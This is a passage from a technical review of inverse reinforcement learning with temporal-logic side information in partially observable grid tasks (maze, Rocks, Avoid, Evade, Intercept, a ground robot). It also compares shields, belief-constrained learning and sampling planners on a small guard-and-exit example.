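| Ten memory states | 18% | almost none |

If each learner had matched SCPForward's score for the true reward before the change of expert, these losses would lower the memoryless learner's score from 39.24 to about 17, and the score of the learner with ten memory states from 46.32 to about 38.

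Even without a formula, memory therefore gives the learner some protection against the extra loss caused by learning from a better-informed expert. With the formula, this loss nearly disappears, but learners with ten memory states still score clearly higher than memoryless ones.

### A large loss from a small difference

The two experts' scores differ by only 0.39, or 0.8 percent. Seeing the whole maze therefore helps very little if an agent has enough memory, because such an agent can find out where it is by walking to the top row. Lack of memory lowers the score far more. The memoryless policy scores 8.59 points less than SARSOP, which is 22 times the difference between the two experts.

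But limited memory cannot fully explain the 57 percent, since the learner in the comparison had the same memory and differed only in its demonstrations. The loss must come from the way the algorithm imitates. This is puzzling because the maze seems an easy case for matching features. At the two doors, the learner could not tell from a recording without outcomes whether the expert wanted the treasure or the trap. In the maze, it can read all three features directly from a recording, because it can count the steps and the target and the bad cells each have their own observation. The experts' feature averages must also be similar in value, because their expected sums under the true weights differ by only about 0.39.

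The outer loop may explain this. A memoryless learner cannot match either expert's features, so the weights never settle. The expert with the full view takes no detours, which may push the time penalty up further. If that penalty grows fast enough compared with the others, cell 14 becomes attractive, because a run ends there just as it does at the target. A formula that keeps the learner out of the bad cells would block this shortcut. The learned weights would show whether this happened.

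Chance is another possible explanation. With ten demonstrations from each expert, one slip into a bad cell changes that feature's average by about a tenth. Repeating the experiment with many new sets of demonstrations would show how much of the 57 percent comes from the information gap and how much from the particular demonstrations recorded.

### Fewer demonstrations

In a separate test, Djeumou and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations between 5 and 15. They used only the expert with the partial view, so there was no information gap. Learners given the formula still scored higher, and the researchers report that this advantage grew as the number of demonstrations fell. The plotted scores range from about 20 to 40 for memoryless learners and from about 40 to 46 for learners with five memory states, so the formula can raise scores much less when the learner has memory.

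If a formula helps even when expert and learner see the same things, some of its benefit under the information gap in the first experiment may come from knowing more about the task in general. Wen and colleagues found such a benefit in their fully visible grid, where the formula made up for demonstrations that never covered one corner. But the maze results also show a more specific effect, because the learners with the formula performed almost as well when the expert changed.

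### The comparison with GAIL

The experiments include one rival method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the learner for behaviour that the classifier labels as the expert's. Over time, the two behaviours become harder to tell apart.

The original GAIL method assumes that the agent sees the state, so Djeumou and colleagues had to adapt it. They trained a policy with GAIL on the fully visible maze, without the formula. In the partially observable maze, the agent uses its observations to form a belief about which cell it is in and applies the policy to that belief.

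GAIL scored higher than the memoryless learner without the formula and lower than the other three kinds of learner. The most informative comparison is with the learner that has ten memory states and no formula. Neither method has the temporal logic side information, so the new algorithm scored higher because of how it learns.

Djeumou and colleagues argue that their adaptation gives GAIL a significant advantage, because it learns on the easier, fully visible problem. The belief is another advantage, since it summarises everything the agent has observed, while a controller has only ten memory states. But training with a full view is also a handicap, because an agent that always sees where it is has no reason to learn how to find out. In the middle corridor, for example, the best move for such an agent is always south, so GAIL does not learn the useful habit of first going up to cell 3. Adding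 a belief afterwards lets the agent use evidence it happens to receive, but the policy still does not look for any. Weihs and colleagues found the same weakness in students of better-informed teachers.

A comparison with Choi and Kim would have been more direct, because their method already infers rewards in POMDPs. Djeumou and colleagues call it the closest work to theirs but did not test against it. They object that methods of this type handle imperfect demonstrations poorly, and that Choi and Kim's relies on existing solvers and cannot use formulas. They also point out that their own examples are orders of magnitude larger than Choi and Kim's. These are good reasons to expect a difference on the large problems, but the maze has only 14 cells, so a test there would have been easy. It would have shown how much of the loss under the information gap is specific to Djeumou and colleagues' algorithm.

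### A formula without demonstrations

Although the formula helps so much, "never in a bad cell" would not be enough to replace demonstrations in this maze. An agent that never leaves the top row satisfies it, like the agent in the dark corner.

With a time penalty, the agent would lose reward while standing still and could stop the loss only by ending the run. Runs end in cell 13 or cell 14, and the formula, with its threshold of 0.9, allows at most one run in ten to end in cell 14. Together, the penalty and the formula would therefore lead the agent to the target, cell 13, in most runs, although neither is defined in terms of the target.

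"Eventually reach the target" states the goal directly, but it is satisfied however long the agent takes, so it gives the agent no reason to hurry. It also allows the agent to pass through cell 12, since a run can continue from there. Only cell 14 is effectively forbidden, because an agent that ends its run there never reaches the target. A designer could exclude cell 12 by writing ¬*bad* U *target*, but the agent would still have no reason to hurry.

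In the maze, the demonstrations mainly show the learner that the expert is in a hurry. A designer who knows this could penalize time and might then not need demonstrations. Demonstrations are more useful when the designer doesn't know how the expert weighs speed against other things. There is little to weigh in the maze, because the quickest safe route to the target is also the best one. The right weights are much less obvious for a vehicle that can choose between a short route over gravel and a long one by road, and a formula about reaching the destination doesn't supply them.

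### Rocks

The second example leaves more to the demonstrations. In Rocks, as Djeumou and colleagues describe it, an agent moves on a grid with two rocks, each of which may be valuable or dangerous. It must collect at least one valuable rock, if there is one, and then leave through an exit. If it finds that both rocks are dangerous, it should leave without any. The agent can see whether it is at an exit or at a dangerous rock, and it can examine neighbouring cells with noisy sensors.

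The specification requires only that the agent eventually reach an exit with probability above 0.995. An agent that ignores the rocks and walks straight out satisfies it. The learner therefore has to infer from the demonstrations that valuable rocks are worth collecting. The learner also has features that give a positive reward for leaving in the right circumstances, a negative reward for standing at a dangerous rock and a penalty for each action.

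On Rocks, as in the maze, Djeumou and colleagues report that the formula reduces the effect of the information gap and that memory improves the score. But the differences due to memory on Rocks are probably small. In the solver comparison with the true reward, memoryless SCPForward came within 1 percent of SARSOP on Rocks but fell 18 percent short in the maze. Rocks is therefore a weak test of memory, but a useful example of a formula that covers only part of a task.

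The 2021 supplement draws a general rule from all the examples. A formula helps against the information gap in problems where the best policy with a full view scores higher than the best policy with a partial view, and memory helps a learner in problems where it also raises the score for a known reward. The part about memory fits the maze well. The part about formulas gives little indication of the size of the effect, since in the maze a difference of 0.39 between the experts accompanied a loss of 57 percent.

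### Tests that are still missing

The features make the learning problem in the maze unusually easy. The designer gives the learner three features, including one for the target and one for bad cells, and the true reward consists of the same three. The learner only has to find their weights, and the formula largely determines the weight for bad cells. A large fixed penalty for bad cells could provide similar help. Comparing the two would show whether the benefit comes from the temporal logic constraint or simply from being told that bad cells are bad. For a requirement as simple as G ¬*bad*, the two may well perform alike. A more demanding test would remove the feature for bad cells, so that the learner could learn about them only from the formula.

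The maze also favours the formula because the agent always notices when it enters a bad cell and the learner knows the model's exact probabilities. Apart from the ground robot test, Djeumou and colleagues ran all their tests on benchmark grids, which come with such a model.

The preprint, the conference paper and the journal article all report the same losses of 57 and 18 percent for the maze, but they describe one experiment. No other research group appears to have published a replication. One would not be hard to do, because the maze is tiny and Djeumou and colleagues supplied their code and models with the paper.

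## Avoiding collisions and detection: how specifications change behaviour

The maze formula only forbids something, and the Rocks formula only requires the agent to leave. A formula of the form "not this until that" can both forbid one thing and require another. In one of the remaining experiments, the agent finished its task with such a formula and hardly moved without it. In another experiment, the formula had no effect.

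Four of the remaining tasks are grid worlds from the same benchmark collection as the maze. Junges and colleagues required almost-sure success in the original versions. Djeumou and colleagues replaced this with a formula and a probability threshold below 1. As in the maze, they collected ten demonstrations from each of two experts.

| Task | What the agent observes | Reward features | Specification | Threshold |
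|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | whether its own cell is an obstacle or an exit | exit, collision, each action | ¬*obstacle* U *exit* | 0.9 |
| Avoid | two players, if they are close and the agent scans | exit, collision, detection, each action | ¬*detected* U *exit* | 0.98 |
| Evade | one player, if it is close and the agent scans | destination, interception, each action | F *destination* | 0.98 |
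| Intercept | as in Evade, plus a camera view across the centre of the grid | interception, the player's escape, each action | F *intercepted* | 0.98 |

### Obstacle: hazards that the agent notices too late

In Obstacle, the agent has to find the exit of a grid with five obstacles that never move. It detects an obstacle only by running into it. The learning algorithm knows the model, and so has a map of the grid, but an agent without memory cannot track its position. All free cells look the same, so the agent must choose its moves with the same probabilities in each of them.

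A 3 by 3 grid shows how avoiding collisions without memory can slow an agent down. Suppose the agent starts in the north-west corner, the exit is in the south-east corner, there is an obstacle in the centre, and moves never fail. An agent that goes east with probability p and otherwise south hits the obstacle if its first two moves differ, which has probability 2p(1 − p). With p = 0.5, it collides in half of its runs. It can meet the threshold of 0.9 with p at about 0.95. It then usually reaches the north-east corner and pushes against the eastern wall until it has chosen south twice, so a successful run takes about 40 steps. A controller with three memory states can go east twice and then south twice, which takes four steps and never leads to a collision.

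With p = 1, the memoryless agent never collides either, but like the agent in the dark corner it never reaches the exit.

Djeumou and colleagues report that the formula and memory both help in Obstacle, as they do in the maze. Memory helps only slightly when the agent knows the true reward. On the 10 by 10 grid, five memory states raise SCPForward's score from 19.71 to 19.77. On a 25 by 25 grid, the memoryless policy scores 19.59, about 1 percent less than SARSOP. Delays probably have little effect on the score in these grids, so an agent that wanders cautiously does almost as well as one that knows its position. A shield can also keep an agent away from fixed hazards. In tests on similar grids in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023), a planner sometimes entered unsafe states without a shield but never with one.

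### Avoid: the agent that stayed where it was

In Avoid, two players patrol the grid on fixed routes that the agent doesn't know. Their speed is uncertain, so the agent can't infer their positions from the elapsed time. It has to scan, which reveals only the players within a fixed radius and, like any other action, reduces its reward. An expert with a full view doesn't need to scan, just as the expert who could see through the two doors didn't need to listen.

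Without the formula, the learned policy kept the agent in place until it sensed a player nearby. Every action reduces the reward, so the agent kept losing reward at each step. With the formula, the agent reached the exit, and Djeumou and colleagues describe this policy as optimal.

Two of the four features, the counts of collisions and detections, help to explain why the agent stays still. An agent that hides has no collisions or detections, just like an expert who crosses the grid successfully. Djeumou and colleagues suggest that the learner concentrated on these two features and neglected the other two.

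The other two features should have corrected this. The motionless agent never reaches the exit, and it takes far more actions than the expert. With a discount factor of 0.999, an endless run has a discounted total of 1,000 actions, while an expert who leaves after 15 steps has a total of about 15. The outer loop responds by repeatedly raising the penalty for each action. Standing still therefore does not solve the feature-matching problem, so the fault must lie in the search. The outer loop may have stopped too early, its step size may have made the weights oscillate, or SCPForward may have returned a poor local optimum.

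In the solver comparison, SCPForward matched SARSOP on Avoid with the true reward and no formula. The features can therefore produce good behaviour with the right weights, but the learner didn't find those weights from the demonstrations.

With the formula, the learner depends less on finding those weights. An agent that stands still never arrives, so it satisfies the strong until with probability 0, which is 0.98 below the threshold. At the published penalty of 10 per unit, it incurs a penalty of 9.8 in every forward problem, whatever the current reward weights are. This penalty favours crossing the grid from the first iteration, even while the learned reward for the exit is still too small.

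### "Never detected" and "not detected until the exit"

A formula that only forbade detection would have given the learner no such reason. Suppose the agent starts in a hiding place, with three cells of open ground between it and the exit. The agent can't be detected in the hiding place, and it leaves with probability p at each step. At each step in the open, the players detect it with probability 0.1. If they don't, it moves to the next cell with probability p and otherwise stays where it is. The run ends when the agent reaches the exit.

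| Probability of moving on, p | Probability of ¬*detected* U *exit* | Probability of G ¬*detected* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two formulas differ only on the agent that never moves, for which they give opposite results. Hesitating is dangerous because the agent spends more time in the open. Even the fastest agent fails in 27 percent of its runs, so with a threshold of 0.98, hiding is the only policy in the table that meets "never detected", and the specification forces the agent to stay put.

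No policy in the table satisfies the strong until with probability 0.98. To meet that threshold, the agent has to make the crossing safer, for example by scanning first and leaving when no player is near. If this lowers the risk to 0.005 per step, the agent crosses undetected with probability 0.985 and satisfies both formulas.

### Evade and Intercept: formulas that may add nothing

In Evade, the agent takes turns with one faster player and has to reach a destination before the player intercepts it. The player cannot enter the top row of the grid, so the agent could stay there safely, but the formula F *destination* rules this out. If an interception ends the run, the formula also requires the agent to avoid interception until it arrives, without a separate condition for it.

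In Evade, learners with the formula earned more reward than those without it, and their results varied much less. Compensating for an information gap doesn't explain this benefit, because Djeumou and colleagues find no such gap in Evade. The best memoryless policy with a partial view is comparable to the best policy with a full view, so a learner can copy the better-informed expert without much harm.

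The smaller variation suggests a different explanation. The algorithm favours random policies, and ten demonstrations may leave the reward weights too weak to limit that randomness. The formula limits how often random choices can make a run fail. If the reward depends only on whether a run succeeds, raising the probability of success from 0.90 to 0.98 cuts the standard deviation of the reward from 0.30 to 0.14 times the difference in reward between a success and a failure.

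Intercept reverses the roles, so the agent has to catch a player who is trying to leave the grid. The agent can move in eight directions and the player in only four, and the agent's camera shows every cell on the west-east line through the centre. The formula, "eventually intercept the player", did not improve the learned policy.

Djeumou and colleagues give two reasons: memoryless policies are already optimal in Intercept, and the reward features can express the formula perfectly. Rewarding a catch and penalising an escape ranks policies by their probability of success, apart from the effect of the penalty for each action. Standing still is not a safe alternative either, because the player then escapes.

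These reasons can't be the whole explanation, because Djeumou and colleagues say the same of Evade, where the formula did help. In Avoid, too, a memoryless policy was good enough, yet the learner failed without the formula. Features that can express a requirement help only if the demonstrations lead the learner to the right weights.

SCPForward applies its penalty only when the probability of satisfying the formula is below the threshold. If the learner's policy without the formula already catches the player in at least 98 percent of runs, the penalty is zero and that policy remains a solution when the designer adds the formula. The agent's speed and camera make this plausible in Intercept, but the published plots cannot confirm it because they show rewards rather than probabilities of satisfying the formula.

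A designer can test for redundancy in the same way, by training a learner without the formula and computing the probability that its policy satisfies the formula. If that probability is above λ, the formula adds nothing to that policy. The result depends on the demonstrations, so the same formula could become useful with a new set that contains more mistakes.

### A vehicle that should keep off the gravel

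The last experiment is closer to the robot that motivated the research. Lennon, a co-author of Djeumou and colleagues' 2021 paper, describes the background in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with High-Level Task Information (Year 1)* (2021). The US Army Research Laboratory, where Lennon works, wants ground vehicles to learn terrain preferences from human teammates. Demonstrators seldom drive on bad terrain, so the recordings don't show whether they avoid a surface because it is slow or because it is dangerous. A designer can supply that distinction as side information.

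The team first tried Wen and colleagues' method for fully visible worlds in a Unity game-engine simulation of Camp Lejeune, a military base. The vehicle learned to prefer road to grass and to stay out of forbidden areas, but not reliably. One possible cause was that the vehicle labels the terrain as it drives, and the label for a place can change when the vehicle sees it from a different position. Lennon also considered that what the vehicle learned in one region might not carry over to another. The uncertain labels led the team to reformulate the problem as a POMDP.

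Djeumou and colleagues later tested their algorithm on a ground robot in a Unity simulation. Their model has 3,350 states, far fewer than the 62,500 cells Lennon thought the Camp Lejeune map might be divided into. The robot sees the terrain within a radius of 4, and each terrain label is correct 90 percent of the time. The learner received ten imperfect demonstrations that crossed gravel, and the specification was ¬*gravel* U *goal* with a threshold of 0.9.

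Without the formula, the learned path crossed gravel, as the demonstrations did. Adding the formula made the robot go around the gravel. Here the formula corrected for demonstrations that broke the rule, whereas at the two doors the expert behaved well but knew more than the learner.

The error rate of the labels matters because the risk of a mistake accumulates along a path. Suppose a vehicle has to cross ten cells, each equally likely to be road or gravel before the vehicle looks, and it enters only cells labelled "road". After one look at each cell, the probability that all ten are road is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. With two matching labels per cell, the probability rises to 0.88, and with three it rises to 0.99. Meeting a threshold of 0.9 therefore takes three looks per cell, and the vehicle has to remember the earlier labels. These probabilities assume that the errors are independent. Further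 looks don't help if a patch of pale gravel looks like road every time.

Demonstrations that break the rule also create a conflict inside the algorithm. If time on gravel is one of the reward features, a robot that obeys the formula spends less time there than the demonstrators did. The outer loop raises the weight for gravel in every iteration to correct this mismatch, so the learned reward favours gravel more and more while the penalty for breaking the rule stays fixed. With the penalty of 10 from the 2021 experiments, even a robot that always breaks the rule loses only 9. Longer training could therefore bring the robot back onto the gravel. A designer can prevent this by removing gravel from the features or by raising the penalty along with the weights.

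Djeumou and colleagues also report a figure of 294 percent for this experiment, but it is unclear what the figure compares, so it is not a usable measure of how much the formula helped. The clearest evidence of the formula's effect is the change in the robot's path.

The formula itself is also ambiguous. Djeumou and colleagues define LTL with the strong until, so the formula requires the robot to reach the goal in at least 90 percent of runs. The until must be strong because they define F φ as "true until φ". With a weak until, this would hold on every run and "eventually" would have no meaning. But they also remark that the specification need not force the robot to reach the goal. That is true of the weak until, which a parked robot satisfies as long as it isn't parked on gravel.

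The difference between the strong and weak until may not matter for the reported path, since the demonstrations also lead to the goal. It would matter if the demonstrations were too poor to make the learner go there. The strong until would still penalise a parked robot, as it did in Avoid, but the weak until would not, so the learner could end up like the motionless agent despite having a formula.

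### Predicting the effect of a formula

A formula is more likely to change behaviour if a policy learned from the demonstrations alone would often violate it. This is a better guide than an information gap alone. The formula helped in Evade, where there was no information gap, and on the gravel the demonstrators broke the rule themselves. An information gap is one cause of violations, but bad demonstrations, too few demonstrations and a poor local optimum can also cause them.

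Whether the agent moves depends on what happens when it does nothing. In Intercept, the player escapes if the agent waits, so waiting leads to failure with or without a formula. In Avoid, as in the maze, nothing forces the agent out of a safe place, and a formula with "never" allows it to stay there. The designer then has to give the agent a reason to move, through either the reward or a strong until.

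The strong until also has a drawback, because its threshold does not distinguish between kinds of failure. Suppose an agent in Avoid scans, sees both players near the exit and withdraws without reaching it. The run counts as a failure, just as if the players had detected the agent. With λ = 0.98, the agent may withdraw in at most 2 percent of runs, even if it is never detected. When the exit is hard to reach, this limit can lead the agent to attempt crossings that a careful designer would want it to abandon.

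A designer can use the automaton's states to separate the two requirements. If a withdrawal also ends the run, the designer can limit the expected count for *failed* to 0.02 and require a count of at least 0.8 for *succeeded*. The agent may then withdraw in up to a fifth of its runs, but the players may detect it in at most one run in fifty. Both constraints are linear in the visitation counts, so they would fit into the linear program that SCPForward solves, although the published algorithm has only one threshold.

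## Shields, belief planners and other ways to supply a specification

Djeumou and colleagues add the formula to the learning problem as a penalty. Other researchers use a formula to block actions, to limit the risks an agent may knowingly take, to guide a search or to test a finished policy. The methods differ in what the designer must know, when they apply the formula, what they guarantee and what drawbacks they have. A small version of the Avoid task illustrates these differences.

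### An exit and an unseen guard

The agent starts in a hiding place, and the exit lies across open ground. A guard walks round a loop of six posts, numbered 0 to 5, and only post 0 overlooks the open ground. At each step, the guard moves to the next post with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays. The guard is equally likely to start at any of the six posts.

The agent can wait, scan or cross. A scan takes one step and shows the guard's post at the end of that step. Crossing takes three steps, and the agent can't scan or turn back on the way. It is in the open after each of the first two steps and at the exit after the third. The specification is ¬*detected* U *exit* with a threshold of 0.98.

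If the guard is at post 1, 2 or 3, crossing is safe because the guard can't reach post 0 in two steps. From post 4, the guard would have to move twice in a row to get there, so the risk is 0.01. The risk is 0.19 if the guard is at post 5 and 0.9 if the guard is already at post 0.

| Rule | Average steps before crossing | Probability of ¬*detected* U *exit* |
|---|---|---|
| Cross without scanning | 0 | 0.817 |
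| Scan, and cross unless the guard is at post 0 | 2.7 | 0.967 |
| The same, but at post 5 take the chance only 58 percent of the time | 4.1 | 0.980 |
| Scan until the guard is at post 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 6 | 0.998 |
| Scan until the guard is at post 1, 2 or 3 | 11 | 1 |

An expert who sees the guard waits for a good moment and never scans. A learner that copies the expert without seeing the guard can't tell when the moment is good, so it succeeds with probability 0.817 however long it waits.

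Djeumou and colleagues' learner could infer from the demonstrations that the expert is in a hurry. The fastest rule in the table that meets the threshold sometimes risks crossing when the guard is at post 5. It uses the whole permitted risk of 2 percent, most of it in a few dangerous runs. But the constraint is soft. With the published penalty of 10 per unit, and ignoring entropy, discounting and other features, the learner does better by breaking the constraint once the learned reward subtracts more than about 0.1 per step. It then crosses whenever the guard is at post 5. Above 0.56 per step, it doesn't scan at all.

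### How a shield blocks actions

A shield removes unsafe actions from the agent's options before the agent chooses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combined shields with deep reinforcement learning for POMDPs.

Their shield tracks the belief's support, the set of states the agent might be in. The set starts with all six posts. If a scan shows post 1, the set shrinks to {1}. If the agent then waits without scanning, the set grows to {1, 2}, then {1, 2, 3}, then {1, 2, 3, 4}. The update uses only the list of possible transitions, not their probabilities.

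Before training, an algorithm computes the winning region, which is the set of all supports from which some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 and never enters a bad state. The shield allows an action only if every support that could result from it lies in the region. In the example, every support with the agent still in hiding is in the region, because the agent can always scan until the guard reaches post 1 and then cross. The shield allows a crossing only if every post in the support is 1, 2 or 3.

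The shielded agent therefore follows the last rule in the table. It is never detected, but it waits almost twice as long as an agent that accepts the risk of 0.01 at post 4. The shield blocks even less risky crossings. If a scan shows the guard at post 1 and the agent then waits three steps, the shield still blocks the crossing because the guard might be at post 4. To detect the agent, the guard would have to move five times in a row, and the probability of that is 1 in 100,000.

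In return, the designer doesn't have to know how fast the guard moves. If the guard moved with probability 0.5, crossing from post 4 would have a risk of 0.25, and the same shield would still be correct. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield for reaching a goal safely needs only the exact set of possible transitions. If the shield only has to avoid bad states, the model may also contain transitions that never happen. But these extra transitions can keep the agent from reaching the goal. If the real guard never leaves post 0, for example, the agent stays safe but waits forever.

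Some tasks have no winning region to stay in. In the two-door task, listening never rules out the trap completely, so a shield would never let the agent open a door. The vehicle with unreliable terrain labels has the same problem. A shield of this kind suits only tasks in which the agent can rule out danger completely.

A shield also can't make the agent move. Waiting is always allowed in the example, so the shield never blocks an agent that stays in its hiding place. Carr and colleagues prove that the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 if it is fair, meaning that it keeps taking every allowed action in any state it keeps visiting. An agent that gives each allowed action a positive probability is fair, but it may take arbitrarily long to reach the goal.

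Deadlines can close this loophole when the agent sees its full state. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) enforces formulas such as "visit the charger within 30 seconds" throughout training. Suppose the charger is 20 metres away and moves at up to 0.5 metres per second, while the robot can always manage at least 1.5 metres per second despite disturbances. In the worst case, the charger is 35 metres away by the deadline and the robot needs 23.3 seconds to reach it, which leaves a margin of 6.7 seconds. The controller corrects the learner's actions so that the margin never drops below zero. This calculation requires the charger's current position, so it doesn't apply directly to targets the agent can't see.

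### What shields did in six tasks

Carr and colleagues tested shields on versions of Obstacle, Avoid, Evade, Intercept and Rocks, and on Refuel, in which a rover must not run out of energy. The agents did not know the transition probabilities or the reward function, and learned from rewards as they acted. The table shows how many of 5,000 episodes had a violation, averaged across the six tasks, for one learning algorithm, REINFORCE.

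| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield, then switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield, then phased out | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent broke the specification in 63 percent of its training episodes. An agent that suddenly lost its shield also did badly, because it had never tried the actions that the shield blocked. Phasing the shield out let the agent occasionally try those actions, and it learned to avoid nearly all of them. This does not guarantee that the agent will meet the specification, so a designer who needs a guarantee has to leave the shield on.

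Shields also made learning faster in several tasks, because the agent survived long enough to find the reward. In Obstacle, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield it couldn't crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps. Giving the agent the support also sped up learning, but less than a shield did. In Obstacle, Carr and colleagues gave an unshielded agent the observation, the support and the list of actions the shield would allow. It still did far worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation.

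In Avoid, an unshielded agent trained on the true rewards settled in a corner that the patrols could not reach, much like the motionless agent in Djeumou and colleagues' experiments. It lost one point for each step of the episode and scored −100, while the best possible score was 991. The search can therefore get stuck on staying put even when the reward is given, which supports the view that Djeumou and colleagues' learner failed because of its search rather than its features.

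In Evade, the shield hardly improved learning. The actions it blocked seldom led to a collision, so avoiding them made little difference to the average reward. A random agent reached the destination in 8 percent of episodes with a shield and 1 percent without one. In one recorded run, the shield also helped the agent gather information, as the ban on dangerous actions did at the two doors. It blocked two of the directions, and the agent scanned instead, which shrank the set of possible states.

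Shielding sometimes lowered the score. In Refuel, the shield sent the rover back to recharge whenever it might otherwise run out of energy. In very short episodes, an unshielded rover could score higher by taking the risk, and it often reached its goal in under 13 steps. This advantage faded in longer episodes.

Computing a shield took between 2 seconds, for an Obstacle grid with 37 states, and 167 seconds, for an Avoid model with 5,976.

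### Building a large shield from small ones

These times rise steeply for larger models, because there are so many possible supports. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into parts and computes a shield for each. In Obstacle, the parts are the four quadrants of the grid. In Evade and Intercept, there are 16 parts, one for each combination of the agent's quadrant and the other player's. A part without the exit gets a local goal on its border with a part that leads to the exit. The agent may take only actions that all the shields allow.

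| Task and grid width | States in the full model | One shield: seconds | Small shields: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 | 37 | 1 | 2 |
| Obstacle, 10 | 101 | 598 | 55 |
| Obstacle, 20 | 401 | time-out | 1,605 |
| Evade, 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 | 213 |
| Evade, 10 | 16,391 | time-out | 1,609 |
| Intercept, 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 | 450 |
| Intercept, 16 | 49,235 | time-out | 4,601 |

The time limit was 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Dividing the model saved a lot of time on all but the smallest grids and made several larger ones solvable. But the state counts don't support the paper's claim that it can handle environments two orders of magnitude larger. The largest model solved with one shield has 10,368 states, and the largest listed for the small shields has 49,235, about five times as many. The paper gives no state count for its largest Evade grid.

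Agents with small shields never violated the specification. They reached the goal in 75 percent of training runs, compared with 90 percent for agents with a single shield, and both kinds of agent succeeded in 95 percent of runs after training. The violation counts for unshielded agents are 3,153 and 1,023, the same as in the earlier paper, although that paper averaged over six tasks and this one uses four, so the counts can't be treated as independent confirmation.

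The proof in the 2025 paper covers avoiding bad states but not reaching the goal, so the agent can still get stuck. Suppose it can move only east or west and might be in either of two rooms that look alike but belong to different parts of the model. One room has a pit to the west and the other has a pit to the east, so one part's shield allows only east, the other's allows only west, and the agent has no action left. A shield for the whole model would have kept the agent out of this situation.

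### Permitting some risk

A shield can also allow small risks. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a tool for agents that see their full state. For every action in every state, it computes the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk is below a threshold. If there are none, it allows the least risky action.

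If the agent could see the guard, a threshold of 0.02 would allow crossing from post 4 and forbid it from post 5. This threshold applies to each decision, whereas Djeumou and colleagues' λ applies to the whole run. Ten decisions with a 2 percent risk each give a total risk of about 18 percent. The designer must also know the transition probabilities, and Pranger and Könighofer describe writing a suitable model as the main remaining effort. When the state is hidden, the risk depends on the belief, and there are infinitely many beliefs to cover.

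Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes*, use formulas that contain inequalities about the agent's belief, such as "the probability that the guard has detected me is below 0.02". They combine the automaton for such a formula with the belief, so each state of the product pairs a belief with an automaton state. The agent always knows its own belief, so it also knows the automaton's state, even when the events themselves are hidden. It may take an action only if it can still satisfy the formula with probability 1 afterwards.

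Suppose the agent can't tell whether the guard has seen it. Crossing from post 4 raises its belief that it has been seen to 0.01, which the formula allows. Crossing from post 5 raises it to 0.19, which the formula forbids. Now suppose an alarm sounds whenever the guard sees the agent. In one of every hundred crossings from post 4, the agent hears the alarm and its belief jumps to 1. Crossing from post 4 no longer satisfies the formula with certainty, so the agent has to wait for post 1, as it does with a shield. The alarm doesn't change the danger, but the better information leaves the agent with fewer options.

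Wang and colleagues propose the method without experiments. They describe the transition and observation probabilities as unknown, yet their algorithm updates the belief with Bayes' rule, which requires both. During training, the agent sometimes explores with arbitrary actions, so it can violate the formula. The published equations also assign the value 1 to every accepting state of the automaton. This works for "eventually exit", because the automaton stays in an accepting state once the agent has exited. But the automaton for "always below 0.02" starts in an accepting state, so the equations would rate every action as safe until a violation had happened.

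*Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also combines a formula with a POMDP's reward, but its formulas are in LTLf and apply to finite runs. The formula expresses requirements such as safety, and the reward expresses goals such as low cost. The designer has to supply the reward, whereas Djeumou and colleagues infer theirs from demonstrations.

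### Planning by sampling

A planner can also choose each action just before the agent takes it. POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010, keeps a collection of sampled states that fit the agent's observations so far. It simulates many runs from these states, builds a tree of possible actions and observations, and averages the results for each action. A version for LTL runs the simulations on the product of the POMDP and the automaton. If the reward is 1 for reaching *succeeded* and 0 otherwise, the average for an action estimates the probability of satisfying the formula.

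The designer needs only a simulator, and the planner never has to cover all beliefs. But simulations can miss rare failures. If the planner simulates 100 crossings from post 4, there is a 37 percent chance that the guard never detects the agent, which makes crossing look perfectly safe. Simulations also run for only a limited number of steps, so the planner may neglect a longer task, such as visiting several places in turn.

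REBA addresses the second weakness. Chen and colleagues look for moments in the simulated runs when the state becomes nearly certain. A belief qualifies if it is concentrated enough, the latest observation added information, and the uncertainty has just fallen. REBA stores the average position as a point on a map and counts how often each action leads from one point to another. It combines this map with the formula's automaton, computes a policy for the combination, and gives the policy's actions a bonus in the tree search.

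In the guard example, a scan identifies the guard's post with certainty, so it would create a point such as "hidden, guard at post 1". Once the map contains a route from that point to the exit, the bonus encourages the planner to keep scanning and then cross. The bonus only changes which actions the search tries first, so it doesn't forbid crossing from post 5.

Chen and colleagues tested REBA on a patrol task in which the agent has to visit three places repeatedly and avoid hazards. REBA completed 11.0 rounds per episode, against 9.4 for the strongest rival planner. With moving obstacles, REBA completed 11.2 and the rival 7.6. In a three-dimensional navigation task, REBA succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and the rival in 15, a difference that could be due to chance. The map and the automaton added 12 to 15 percent to the computing time.

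Another test shows where the benefit comes from. In this test, the planners had to make repeated visits in a world where observations were clear in some places and poor in others.

| Version | Rounds completed | Successful trials | Safety violations per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete REBA | 9.23 | 30 of 30 | 0.00 |
| Without the test for near-certain beliefs | 8.70 | 30 of 30 | 0.00 |
| Without the formula's guidance | 6.50 | 10 of 30 | 1.43 |
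| Tree search only | 2.73 | 28 of 30 | 0.07 |

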